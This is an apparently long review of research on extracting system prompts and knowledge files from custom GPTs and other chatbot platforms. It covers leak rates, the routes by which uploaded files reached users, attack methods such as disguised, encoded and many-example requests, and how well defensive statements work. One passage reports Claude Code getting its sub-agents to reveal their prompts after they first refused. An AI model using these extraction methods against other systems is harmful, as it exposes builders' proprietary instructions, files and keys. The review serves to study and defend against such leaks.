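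| Assumption about the 107 unread GPTs | Leak rate with a statement | Leak rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| All had a defensive statement | 1,672 of 2,157 (77.5%) | 7,843 of 7,843 (100%) |
| None had one | 1,672 of 2,050 (81.6%) | 7,843 of 7,950 (98.7%) |

In both cases, about four in five GPTs with a defensive statement leaked in response to a plain request, compared with nearly all the others. The rate for defended GPTs may be higher, because some GPTs left out the defensive statement when they revealed the rest of their instructions. If that happened in the first phase, the researchers would have counted those GPTs as undefended.

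GPTs with a defensive statement leaked less often, but the statement may not be the only reason. A builder who writes one may also take other precautions, such as turning off Code Interpreter. Researchers can test the statement by itself by adding it to a prompt and changing nothing else. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on prompts whose text the researchers knew. Without a defense, GPT-4 leaked between 86% and 98.5% of one set of prompts, depending on the attack, and GPT-4.1 leaked between 44.5% and 67.5% of the same set. With a defensive instruction, neither model leaked any of them.

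This is far better than the protection most builders in the store achieved. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because the laboratory researchers counted a success only if the extracted text had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, a threshold a partial leak could miss. Thousands of builders wrote the statements in the store, and many of those are probably weaker than one written for an experiment. Attackers can also adapt, and requests refined by hand worked on two thirds of the GPTs that had resisted all of Wei and Xue's scripted requests.

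Defensive statements seem to have become more common since then, but they have not stopped leaks. In their 2026 tests on six platforms, Yang and colleagues found defensive statements in about 52% of the applications that leaked, compared with about 21% of the GPTs that leaked their instructions in Wei and Xue's tests.

### What the longer statements contained

Wei and Xue then compared the defensive statements. They called a statement weak if the GPT leaked in response to plain requests, moderate if it leaked in response to scripted disguised requests, and strong if it leaked only in response to hand-refined ones. Stronger statements were generally longer, although the instructions as a whole were about the same length in all three groups.

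Weak statements typically just told the model not to reveal its instructions. Moderate ones added examples of requests to refuse and a scripted reply. Strong ones told the model to give that reply whenever a question strayed from the GPT's subject, and could also describe how a suspicious user behaves.

A rule that limits a GPT to its subject has an advantage over a list of forbidden requests, because the builder does not have to foresee every way an attacker might disguise a request. A cooking GPT that answers only questions about cooking can refuse an unfamiliar task without recognizing it as an attack. But it will also refuse harmless questions outside its subject.

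Builders should be careful about relying on these results. The labels "strong" and "weak" are based on how well each GPT resisted, so GPTs with strong statements resisted better by definition. The differences in length and content are informative, but they occur together, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the examples, the scripted reply and length. Wei and Xue do not report how many weak statements contained examples. If many did, adding examples would help less than the comparison suggests.

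Even the strong defensive statements were readable only because they had failed to keep the GPTs' instructions secret. The statements in the 53 GPTs that leaked nothing might be the most useful to study, if those GPTs had any.

Some GPTs leaked in response to a request that their builder had listed as forbidden. Wei and Xue suggest this happens because a model does not always output the most likely next token, so it sometimes departs from its instructions. Even if this is unlikely on any one try, repeated tries make it more likely to happen at least once.

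They recommend a filter that applies fixed rules to the user's message before the model reads it. It would always block a listed request but could miss a disguised one. Builders can't add such a filter through the form they fill in, so OpenAI would have to provide it.

Ogundoyin and colleagues had similar trouble explaining why some GPTs resist attacks. They asked the 21 GPTs that withstood all seven of their attacks which OpenAI model they used. Eleven refused to answer, and the other ten named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, as did 114 GPTs that had failed every attack. The researchers inferred that the builders' own protections explained the resistance. They may be right, but a model's account of its own version is unreliable, and these 21 GPTs had not revealed the instructions that would contain such protections.

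## How uploaded files leaked

A GPT's instructions leak when the model writes them out, so researchers test for leaks by trying to get the model to write them. Knowledge files pass through more stages and can leak at any of them. OpenAI stores the files on its servers, splits their text into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which lets a search tool find the chunks closest to a user's question. If Code Interpreter is on, OpenAI also puts the files in the workspace where the model runs code. Some of these stages don't involve the model, so a GPT can refuse every request for a file that OpenAI has already sent to the user's browser.

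Xinyue Shen and three colleagues traced these routes in *When GPT Spills the Tea*. In July 2024, they gathered the public details of 651,022 GPTs by searching the store for the 10,000 most common English words. Of these, 154,870 (23.79%) had knowledge files, averaging about four each. PDFs were by far the most common type. The researchers then selected the 1,000 most used GPTs and 500 random ones. They opened conversations with the 1,466 that were still available and recorded what OpenAI's servers sent to the browser.

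### Five routes

| Route | What it exposed | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Store metadata | Each file's ID and type, and the number of files | Nothing |
| Start-up message | IDs, titles, types and sizes | Nothing |
| Search results | Titles and the full text of many files | Run its usual search |
| Code workspace | The original files | Run code for the user |
| The model's answer | Titles and text, sometimes incomplete or invented | Answer the request |

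In the first two routes, OpenAI's server sent more data than the page needed. When a user searched the store, the server sent the ID and type of every file along with each GPT's name and description. When the user opened a conversation, a start-up message added the files' titles and sizes. These details are often harmless, but Shen and colleagues point out that a builder who handles medical records might object even to exposed IDs, because someone could use them to help identify a patient.

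The search results were much more revealing and exposed 55.3% of the files in the GPTs the researchers tested. Many GPTs ran the search tool as soon as a conversation began, and each result sent a file's title and full text to the browser, although the chat window did not display them. The researchers saw the same results whether they asked about the files or sent an empty message.

Whether a file leaked depended largely on its size. OpenAI appeared to process the smallest files first and stop at a total of roughly 100,000 tokens. If a GPT had files of 20,000, 30,000, 45,000 and 200,000 tokens, the first three would reach the browser and the last would not. Word documents leaked 89% of the time and PDFs 51%, perhaps because PDFs tend to be longer. But size cannot be the only factor, because only 2 of 37 Python files leaked, even though Python files are usually short.

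Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, found the same leak in a separate sample. Among the 1,000 most popular GPTs in each of eight categories, they identified 1,331 with files. They could not open 165 of these, and 24 more responded too slowly to record. They recovered complete files from the traffic of 618 of the remaining 1,142. The 3,645 recovered files included a bank's internal audit records.

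Yan and colleagues report a leak rate of 46.4%, but they divide by all 1,331 GPTs, including 189 they never tested. Among the GPTs they did test, the rate was 54.1%. The same problem may explain why writing GPTs leaked so rarely in their results. Only 4 of 130 writing GPTs leaked files through their traffic, and only 6 did when asked, while more than half of the GPTs in every other category leaked files when asked. If most of the untested GPTs were in the writing category, writing GPTs would appear safe because the untested ones were counted as not leaking.

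Yan and colleagues also checked 20 GPTs by hand and found that some listed more files in their answers than the traffic contained. One listed ten files, but only five had reached the browser. They could not fully explain the gap. The size limit that Shen and colleagues found would produce it, because a model can list a file that was too large for OpenAI to send.

### The code workspace

The code workspace exposed the original file, with its layout and images, which could then be reused in another application. OpenAI had tried to prevent this. When Shen and colleagues ran their tests, the builder could download a knowledge file from the workspace, but anyone else who tried got an error. OpenAI had probably added this restriction after the first weeks, when users could download files just by asking.

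The control protected the original files but not copies made inside the workspace. Shen and colleagues tested this weakness on 450 GPTs with knowledge files.

| Code Interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that leaked original files | Files they held | Files downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 (95.95%) | 1,266 | 1,177 (92.97%) |
| Off | 154 | 0 (0%) | 587 | 0 (0%) |

In the earlier survey of the 10,000 most popular GPTs, researchers also tried to download original files, with little success. They blamed unknown problems in OpenAI's systems, but the access control was the likely cause.

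With no leaks in 154 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%, but there is good reason to believe it is zero. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* tells builders whose GPTs cannot return downloadable files to check first that Code Interpreter is on. Without it, a GPT has no workspace from which to offer a download. Code Interpreter had only made instructions easier to extract, but it was what let users download the original files.

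Of the 12 GPTs that had Code Interpreter on and did not leak, six had a technical fault and could not produce a download link for any file, even one the user had supplied. The other six had defensive statements, and their models refused. Excluding the six with the fault, 284 of 290 GPTs leaked, or 97.9%. The six refusals did not keep the files' contents secret, because the text could still reach the browser through the search results. They also do not show how often a defensive statement works, because Shen and colleagues did not count how many of the 284 GPTs that leaked also had one.

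The researchers then estimated how many GPTs in the whole store were at risk. In their metadata, 83,208 GPTs had both files and Code Interpreter, so

83,208 × 0.9595 ≈ 79,838

Allowing for sampling error in the 95.95%, about 77,400 to 81,500 GPTs had files that someone could probably have downloaded in 2024. Nobody knows how many files people actually took.

The estimate also assumes that the 296 GPTs were typical of the 83,208, but they may not have been. Code Interpreter was on in 66% of the 450 GPTs tested but in only 54% of all GPTs with files, a gap that chance would almost never produce in a simple random sample of that size. One possible explanation is that the researchers drew the 450 from the GPTs they had already opened, most of which were among the most used. This would change the estimate only if popular GPTs leaked more or less often than others with the same settings. Less popular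 GPTs could not have leaked much more often, because the leak rate in the test was already close to 100%.

### How accurate the file lists were

Earlier researchers had mostly asked a GPT for its files and counted a leak if it named some, without being able to check whether the names were real. Shen and colleagues already had the true titles from the start-up message and the search results. They sent a request adapted from the survey of the 10,000 most popular GPTs and compared the answers with those titles.

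| | Code Interpreter on | Code Interpreter off |
|---|---|---|
| Files compared | 4,515 | 2,005 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 65.4% |
| Precision (share of the names given that were real) | 87.9% | 67.6% |
| Recall (share of the real files that the GPT named) | 84.2% | 65.4% |

Some GPTs left files out, and others listed files that didn't exist. The columns probably differ because a model with Code Interpreter can look up what is in its workspace, while one without it has to rely on the text it has received.

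A study that counts leaking GPTs can be right even when many of the file lists are wrong, because a GPT that names three of its four files has still leaked. Yu and colleagues' count of 24 leaks out of 24 could therefore still be right. But if a GPT has no files and invents a list, a researcher who relies on its answer will count a leak that didn't happen.

Su and colleagues reported file leaks from 412 of their 1,000 GPTs. If 23.79% of GPTs have files, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 238 that could leak any. Their sample was not random and probably contained more, but the GPTs may still have hallucinated some of the leaked files.

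Yan and colleagues had a similar problem when they questioned GPTs directly. Their program looked for refusals and for statements that the GPT had no files, so it would have counted an invented list as a leak. They recorded leaks from 813 GPTs when they asked in ordinary language and from 885 when they typed a computer command instead. The evidence is firmer for the 618 GPTs whose files they recovered from network traffic.

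### Copying text without Code Interpreter

Turning off Code Interpreter stops the downloads, but not the slower copying that Willison had warned about, in which a user pieces a document together from a GPT's answers. When a GPT searches its files, the model receives the builder's instructions *p*, the user's message *q* and the passages *R(q)* that the search tool found for that message:

r = f(p + R(q) + q)

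The user writes *q*, so they influence both which passages the tool retrieves and what the model does with them. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much text a user could get this way.

They first connected open models to a collection of 1,165 new Wikipedia articles and asked each model to repeat the passages it had retrieved. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, another measure based on the longest shared series of words, with a maximum of 100. The best small model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 80, and the best large one, with 72 billion, scored 99. Models trained to follow instructions scored an average of 66 points higher than the same models without that training, because they were better at doing what a user asked.

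The simple version of the attack did not work on ChatGPT, which refused it or returned nothing, so Qi and colleagues disguised the request as a task for the search tool. In March 2024 they tried this attack, which did not require Code Interpreter, on 25 GPTs in sensitive fields such as law, finance and medicine. Seventeen leaked text from their files on the first query and the other eight on the second, with an average of about 750 words per query.

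To measure how much of a whole collection they could recover, they sent 100 queries to each of two GPTs whose source texts they knew. One was a public GPT based on the Harry Potter novels, and the other was one they had built from the Wikipedia articles. They removed repeated passages from the responses and divided the length of what remained by the length of the original.

| Source text | Length | Share recovered | Approximate words recovered |
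|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter novel | 77,000 words | 41.7% | 32,000 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1,569,000 words | 3.2% | 50,500 |

More text leaked from the Wikipedia collection than from the Harry Potter novel, although it was a much smaller percentage of the total because the collection was 20 times as long. The collection is also the better test of leakage because its articles were too recent to be in the model's training data. The novel probably was in that data, so the model could have reproduced some of it without the uploaded file.

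At 750 words per query, copying all the articles would take at least 2,100 queries. ChatGPT subscribers could send about 40 messages every three hours at the time, so one account would need more than six days, and longer in practice because many queries return the same passages. The message limit protects an archive far better than the short documents that many builders upload, since a 3,000-word handbook might take only four queries.

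### What the leaked files contained

Many builders had uploaded other people's work. Two members of Shen's team reviewed 566 PDFs downloaded through the code workspace. They classed a file as infringing if it carried an explicit notice forbidding reproduction, and as potentially legitimate if it was a research paper, lecture slides or an openly licensed document. They classed files with only a copyright symbol as unknown.

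Two reviewers classified 163 files (28.8%) as infringing, 365 as potentially legitimate and 38 as unknown. They agreed on 94.7% of the files at first and settled the rest by discussion. The infringing files included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, documents from a listed company worth about $400 million, and training materials for certification exams that cost more than $2,000.

Shen and colleagues call the 28.8% an approximate lower bound, since a work can be under copyright without a notice. But it could be too high as a measure of infringement, because the builder may hold the rights or have permission to use the work. A company may upload its own training manual, for example. The abstract of *When GPT Spills the Tea* applies the percentage to leaked files in general, although the reviewers looked only at PDFs. The figure for text files and images might be quite different.

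A GPT that answers questions from a textbook already competes with the book to some extent, and one that leaks the PDF harms the publisher further by distributing the book itself. Shen and colleagues argue that US copyright law obliges OpenAI to remove infringing files promptly, and they consider its efforts inadequate. Qi and colleagues suggest that copyright owners could use extraction to check whether a GPT's builder had uploaded a particular work.

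### Defensive statements and decoy files

Shen and colleagues chose three defensive statements from the six GPTs that had refused to hand over their files. They combined each statement with three ordinary sets of instructions from a public collection and also tested each one alone, for a total of 12 GPTs. Every GPT had the same four knowledge files and had Code Interpreter turned on. The table gives the share of the files that leaked.

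| Other instructions | Long list of confidentiality rules | Stock refusal | Short ban on downloads and copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First set | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Act as a web developer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question the user like Socrates | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The long list of rules protected every file when it was the GPT's only instruction, but it protected none when the GPT also had a job to do. In one case, the stock refusal worked only when combined with the first set of instructions. All three statements came from GPTs that had resisted the attack, so a builder who copied one would have had good reason to expect it to work.

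The short ban did best, which Shen and colleagues attribute to its explicit wording. But it came from a GPT about Magento, a program for running online shops, and it also told the model to answer only questions about Magento. None of the test GPTs was about Magento, so this rule might have made them refuse file requests as off-topic, just as it would make them refuse their normal work. With only four files per GPT and no reported repeats, the test cannot show which part of the statement mattered, but it does show that builders need to test a defensive statement inside their own GPT.

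Asking the model not to repeat its files helped even less in Qi and colleagues' test of text copying. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, it reduced the share of text they recovered from 88.9% to 87.6%. Changing how the model processes its input, so that it gives the user's message no more weight than the retrieved passages, reduced the share to 58.0%, and combining the two measures reduced it to 52.3%. Builders of custom GPTs cannot change how the model processes its input because they do not have access to its inner workings.

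Against leaks through search results, Shen and colleagues suggest decoys. A builder would upload files of random text totaling about 100,000 tokens, so that OpenAI reached its size limit before it got to the real files. They do not report testing this, and by their own account it could not protect short documents. OpenAI sends the smallest files first, so each decoy has to be smaller than the file it protects, and a GPT can have only 20 files. With 19 decoys, the real file would have to be longer than about

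100,000 / 20 = 5,000 tokens

which is several thousand words. Anything shorter would still reach the browser.

### Whether OpenAI has closed the routes

Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged them. They do not say that OpenAI fixed anything. The company had already warned builders in November 2023 that users could download files when Code Interpreter was on, according to The Decoder. It later began leaving the tool off by default in new GPTs, according to a post about files leaking between GPTs on the security blog Embrace the Red. The new default did not protect files when builders turned the tool on, and by July 2024 more than half of the GPTs with files had it on.

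OpenAI has not announced a fix where builders would look for one. The latest entry in its *GPT Release Notes* dates from May 2024, before Shen and colleagues ran their tests. OpenAI says the list may be incomplete, so it may have made a fix without listing it. On its current help page about building GPTs, OpenAI does not promise that knowledge files will stay private, and it explains how to make a GPT quote from them.

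GPTs were still leaking the text of their files in late 2025. Wu and colleagues tested top-ranked GPTs running on GPT-4o and GPT-5 and obtained the contents of the knowledge files in every attempt. However, only five of the GPTs had files, so the result is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

Evidence about downloads in 2026 comes from builders on OpenAI's forum and is contradictory. *Custom GPT code interpreter doesn't work on non-creator accounts* reports that adding any knowledge file to a GPT stopped Code Interpreter from working for everyone except the builder. If OpenAI did this on purpose, it closed the download route by disabling the tool. The builder thought it was a bug, because it broke a GPT that needed both features, and later wrote that OpenAI had done nothing about it. Earlier, in January, *Suddenly, my GPT stopped recognizing the file path for knowledge-base files*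 reported that a file had vanished from the workspace. The file was back the next day, so OpenAI was evidently still putting knowledge files there at that point.

A third builder may have found a new way to open uploaded files. In *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, the builder described tapping a citation in the iPhone app and seeing an entire file of proprietary data. The builder was using the account that created the GPT, so other users may not have been able to open the file. Someone replied that builders should treat everything a GPT can read as public and, like Ogundoyin and colleagues, suggested keeping private data on an outside service.

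None of these reports covers the metadata, the start-up message or the search results. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026, but a new model would not close those three routes, because OpenAI would have to change what its servers send. Other platforms show that this is possible. When Shen and colleagues ran the same checks on FlowGPT, a smaller platform for custom chatbots, they found no file data in the traffic, and the bot refused every request for its files. On Poe they found one route, the bot's answer, along with a window of sources that showed users the files' titles and text.

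## Newer models and six platforms, late 2025 to 2026

Nearly all the tests up to 2024 covered only OpenAI's store. By late 2025 OpenAI had replaced the models behind the store's GPTs with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and in 2026 researchers tested five other companies' platforms alongside the store. Applications leaked about as often as before, but the newest models, tested outside any store, leaked much less.

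### The top-ranked GPTs on GPT-4o and GPT-5

Wu and colleagues tested the 96 GPTs that the store ranked highest in late 2025, 12 in each of eight categories. They first sent each one a plain request for its instructions. This worked on 80.2%, which corresponds to 77 GPTs. All 12 GPTs in the category for OpenAI's own products leaked their instructions, and without them the rate was 65 of 84, or 77%.

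Ogundoyin and colleagues had found a rate between 92% and 93% with a single plain request. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% interval for 77 of 96 is about 71% to 88%. Better models may be part of the reason, but the samples also differed. Ogundoyin and colleagues drew their GPTs at random, while Wu and colleagues chose the store's most successful ones, whose builders have the most reason to write a defensive statement. Wu and colleagues also ran each test several times and reported only results that stayed the same, which makes their count a little stricter.

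They then tried 12 other methods on the 19 GPTs that had refused.

| Method | GPTs that leaked, out of 19 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-known older jailbreaks | 0 each | 0% |
| Two methods, including a disguised purpose | 2 each | 10.5% |
| Three methods, including role play | 4 each | 21.1% |
| Two methods, including a fixed answer format | 5 each | 26.3% |
| An encoded request | 12 | 63.2% |
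| A long message full of examples | 16 | 84.2% |

Wu and colleagues think the older jailbreaks failed because OpenAI had trained its models on them. The best of the newer methods failed on only three GPTs, and another method may have worked on those. At least 93 of the 96 GPTs (96.9%) therefore leaked, almost the same as the 97.2% that Yu and colleagues reported in 2023. In about one case in five, though, an attacker now had to do more than ask.

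These figures depend on a weak test of success, because Wu and colleagues had no original instructions to compare with what the GPTs produced. The test is weakest for the most successful method, a long message full of examples. The examples show the model what sort of answer to give, so it may give that sort of answer even when it isn't copying its instructions. The 80.2% from the plain request is more reliable.

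The researchers also wrote a defensive statement and added it to GPTs they had rebuilt from leaked material. It called the instructions secret, listed common kinds of attack and supplied harmless text to output instead. Attacks worked on 96.3% of the rebuilt GPTs without the statement and on none with it. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 27, which is small enough that the true rate of successful attacks with the statement could still be as high as 13%. Nobody tried to design an attack against this statement, and the researchers left its effect on the GPTs' ordinary work for later study.

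### From Poe to six platforms

The first large test outside OpenAI's store was on Poe, where builders can publish their instructions. For *PLeak*, Bo Hui and colleagues counted 7,165 applications there and found that 3,945 (55%) kept their instructions private. They picked 50 at random from the public ones, so they knew the actual instructions for each.

The researchers had a program search for strings of tokens that made a small open model repeat its instructions. They sent four of these strings to each of the 50 applications and kept the text that the replies had in common. This recovered the instructions of 34 applications (68%) word for word, ignoring punctuation. The best set of handwritten requests did so for 20%. When the researchers simulated a filter that deleted sentences of the instructions from each reply, their method still recovered 30%, while the handwritten requests recovered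 none.

The 20% rate is lower than the rates from OpenAI's store, but it excludes any text with even one wrong word. The texts recovered by the handwritten requests had an average similarity in meaning of 0.77 to the originals, so many applications had probably leaked most of their content. The instructions were short, averaging 97 tokens. Their builders had also published them and so had no reason to defend them, which means private applications may be harder to attack. Hui and colleagues found no difference between public and private instructions, but they checked this only on an application of their own.

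Yang and colleagues published a much broader test in June 2026. They took 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. They attacked them with requests that people had already shared online, so anyone could have done the same.

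| Platform | Leaked, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |
| All six | 1,064 of 1,200 | 88.7% |

Yang and colleagues did not disclose which letter stands for which platform, so the rates can't be matched to companies. The table still shows that 877 of the 1,000 applications on the other five platforms leaked if OpenAI's store had the highest rate, and 902 if it had the lowest. Either way, about nine in ten leaked, so moving from OpenAI to another company would not usually have protected a builder.

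Four in five applications on Platform D leaked, but it may still have been safer than most platforms, because chance would rarely produce such a wide spread between samples of 200. Its model, a filter, or more careful builders could explain the difference.

The overall rate is a little lower than most of the 2025 rates, but Yang and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted a leak only if the builder confirmed it or seven out of ten replies matched. They could contact 368 builders directly. If each had one leaking application, the evidence for about two thirds of the 1,064 leaks must be matching replies and the researchers' judgment.

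### What the leaked instructions contained

Every leak revealed the application's task logic (what the application is supposed to do and the rules it follows). More sensitive material leaked much less often. About 5.1% of the leaking applications exposed workflow details, such as which tools they call and with what inputs, and 4.7% exposed content from their knowledge bases. Another 2.9% exposed the builder's personal details, sometimes including a phone number or home address.

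Access secrets, such as API keys, turned up in 1.6% of the leaking applications, or about 17. An API key is a password-like code that lets a program use an outside service at the owner's expense. The builder of a popular travel planner had put a key for Amap, a Chinese map service, in the instructions so that the application could plan routes. The builder canceled the key after hearing from the researchers. Many of the builders who replied were surprised, because they had assumed users could not access the instructions.

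A few leaks (0.8%), mostly on platform A, contained the platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks. An attacker who reads these rules can write requests that avoid them on any application that uses the same model. The platforms acknowledged the reports, and two rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had a defensive statement. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had one. If all 136 did, 553 of the 689 applications with a defensive statement leaked, or 80%, and if fewer did, the rate was higher. Wei and Xue's counts had also put the leak rate for GPTs with a defensive statement at about four in five, and they had used only plain requests.

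### Why defensive statements lose influence

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how models use the text they have read. For each new token, a model computes a list of numbers *q* and compares it with a list *kᵢ* for every earlier token *i*. The comparison produces a score *sᵢ*, and the model turns the scores into weights *aᵢ* that add up to 1:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

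Here *d* is the length of the lists. The weights, known as attention, determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Because of the exponential, a token that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 7.4 times the weight.

The researchers measured the average attention on the tokens of the defensive statement (A_def) and on those of the attacker's message (A_adv), and computed

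A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A ratio of 0.5 means that the two texts get equal attention per token. Yang and colleagues combined 10 sets of instructions, 200 attack messages and 100 defensive statements, making 200,000 tests for each model, and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the instructions had leaked. The ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded. They call this attention drift and describe it as a shift away from the defensive statement while the model writes its reply, although the imbalance was already visible at the first token.

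The researchers traced the shift through each step of the calculation. The model's internal representations of the two texts were about equally strong, and the lists *kᵢ* differed only slightly. The scores differed clearly, and the exponential enlarged that difference. Their explanation is that *q* reflects the reply the model is about to give. The user's latest message is usually more relevant to that reply than a general rule further back, so its tokens score higher. A defensive statement can therefore be clear and still have little effect on what the model writes.

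The averages explain only part of this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean positive score was 0.73 for tokens in the attacker's message and 0.63 for tokens in the defensive statement, a difference that gives a token only about 10% more weight. If the exponential causes most of the shift, most of its effect must come from a few tokens with much higher scores.

A low ratio could also be the result of a successful attack rather than its cause. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a short sequence of numbers and inserted it right after the defensive statement to draw attention back to it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the average leak score from 6.1 to 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the quality of ordinary answers fell only from 7.6 to 7.1. The result supports their account but does not prove it, because the training also directly rewarded the model for refusing. Only a platform could use this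 defense, since a builder can add only text.

The attention measurements come from three small open models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Researchers cannot see the attention inside the commercial models that most stores use. The same mechanism may well operate in those models, but a larger model with more training in ranking instructions could give a defensive statement much more weight.

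### The newest models

Tests on models outside the stores give a better idea of whether such training helps. In *Just Ask*, Zheng and colleagues attacked 41 commercial models with an AI agent that chose its own approach, allowing 20 attempts on each. They counted all 41 as successes because different requests produced similar text. Extraction took an average of 4.8 turns for models available only through their developers' services and 1.3 for open models that hobbyists had modified. But output from about 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, so some of the text may have been consistent but false.

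Leaks are easier to measure when researchers plant secrets in the prompt, because they know exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with three secrets in its system prompt and no added defense. A second copy of each model acted as the attacker. All three models leaked all three secrets, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10 rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more slowly, over the course of 300 rounds.

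Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, covered far more models, taking 363 from the October 2026 catalog of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and a detailed order never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided for much of the time by a researcher, then tried to get the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50, and the other 17 could not take part for technical reasons. For 116 of the 296, a single message with a disguised task was enough.

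The 50 that held out include most of the newest models from the leading American companies:

| Developer | Gave up the code | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 to 3.8 Flash |
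| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |

This is the best sign so far that newer models leak secrets less easily. Serpa and colleagues stopped attacking a model once it had leaked, so the models that did not leak faced the most attempts. Late in the project, about 2,700 further conversations yielded only one more code. Progress was uneven, though, since three of GPT-5's successors leaked even though GPT-5 did not.

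Serpa and colleagues stress that a failed attack does not prove a model secure. Their test also differs from a store GPT in two ways that favor the model. Every system prompt contained a strong defensive statement, which many builders never write. Only revealing the exact code counted as a leak, so a model would still have passed if it had described the rest of its prompt in full, even though this would expose what a builder with valuable instructions needs to protect. Wu and colleagues' tests predate most of the models that resisted the attacks, so they cannot show whether custom GPTs running on those models leak less.

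### Longer and more structured instructions

Builders now write longer instructions too, especially for agents, which need descriptions of their tools and rules for using them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* that this makes extraction less accurate. They gave GPT-4o 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest were about 100 tokens long and only described a character for the model to play, while the most complex were commercial prompts, some with more than 4,000 tokens. The text extracted by an existing attack matched the original less closely at each higher level.

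At the fourth level the researchers also added defenses, such as reminders and dummy prompts, and many commercial prompts have defenses too, so the decline over the first three levels is the clearer evidence that length and structure matter. Accuracy also fell when the researchers hid the model's reasoning and tool use and showed the attacker only its final answer, as many agents do.

Part of the difficulty is measuring success on a long prompt. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to look up a user's calendar and summarize the coming events. A version that tells the agent to refuse each step scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L because most of the words are the same, even though it means the opposite. The researchers therefore also counted how many of the prompt's key terms, such as tool names and specific rules, appeared in the extracted text.

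By that measure, a plain attack recovered an average of 17% of the key terms from the 150 prompts, and a new method that reconstructs the prompt section by section recovered 31%. The researchers then tested six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a computer. The plain attack recovered no key terms from any of them, while the new method recovered 4% to 77%.

A defensive statement helped more against this kind of loss than the store results suggest. In a separate test of the new method, adding such a statement cut the share of key terms recovered from 50% to 15%, although similarity in meaning fell only from 81 to 73 out of 100. An attacker could still learn roughly what the prompt was for, but far less about how it worked. *Just Ask* reports a similarly small effect on meaning. A simple defensive statement reduced the quality of extraction by 6.0%, and one that described known attacks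 reduced it by 18.4%. Li and colleagues did not test any attacks designed to get around a defense.

These findings cast little doubt on the leak rates measured in the stores. The Poe applications in *PLeak* had instructions about as short as the simplest prompts that Li and colleagues tested, and many custom GPTs have only a few sentences of instructions. A chatbot in a store also shows the user its whole answer. But a leak rate from the GPT Store is a poor guide to how much an attacker would recover from an agent with thousands of tokens of instructions.

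Long system prompts can also leak in full. When Zheng and colleagues simply asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its system prompt, it disclosed all 6,973 tokens. The smaller agents that work under it refused at first, but disclosed their prompts when Claude Code itself tried a different approach. The researchers could compare one of these prompts with text recovered from the published software, and the two had a similarity in meaning of 0.94.

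## Copies made from extracted instructions

Leaked instructions harm most builders only if someone uses them, for example by pasting them into a new GPT and publishing it as a rival. Researchers have tested how well such copies work and found that copying is easy. Several teams have also searched the stores for GPTs that look like copies, but those results are harder to interpret because two GPTs can be alike without either being stolen.

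### How well a rebuilt GPT works

Wei and Xue gave each of their 50 imitation GPTs the original's name, description and extracted instructions. They then asked each copy and its original the example questions from the original's welcome page, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning.

For this measure, a small language model converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

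cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Answers with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score near 0.

Even a perfect copy would score less than 1, because ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random and so answers the same question differently each time. Wei and Xue therefore also compared the original with itself to find the score to expect from a perfect copy.

| Source of the copy's instructions | Original against itself | Original against copy | Gap |
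|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 0.825 | 0.814 | 0.011 |
| Reconstruction from conversation alone | 0.808 | 0.768 | 0.040 |

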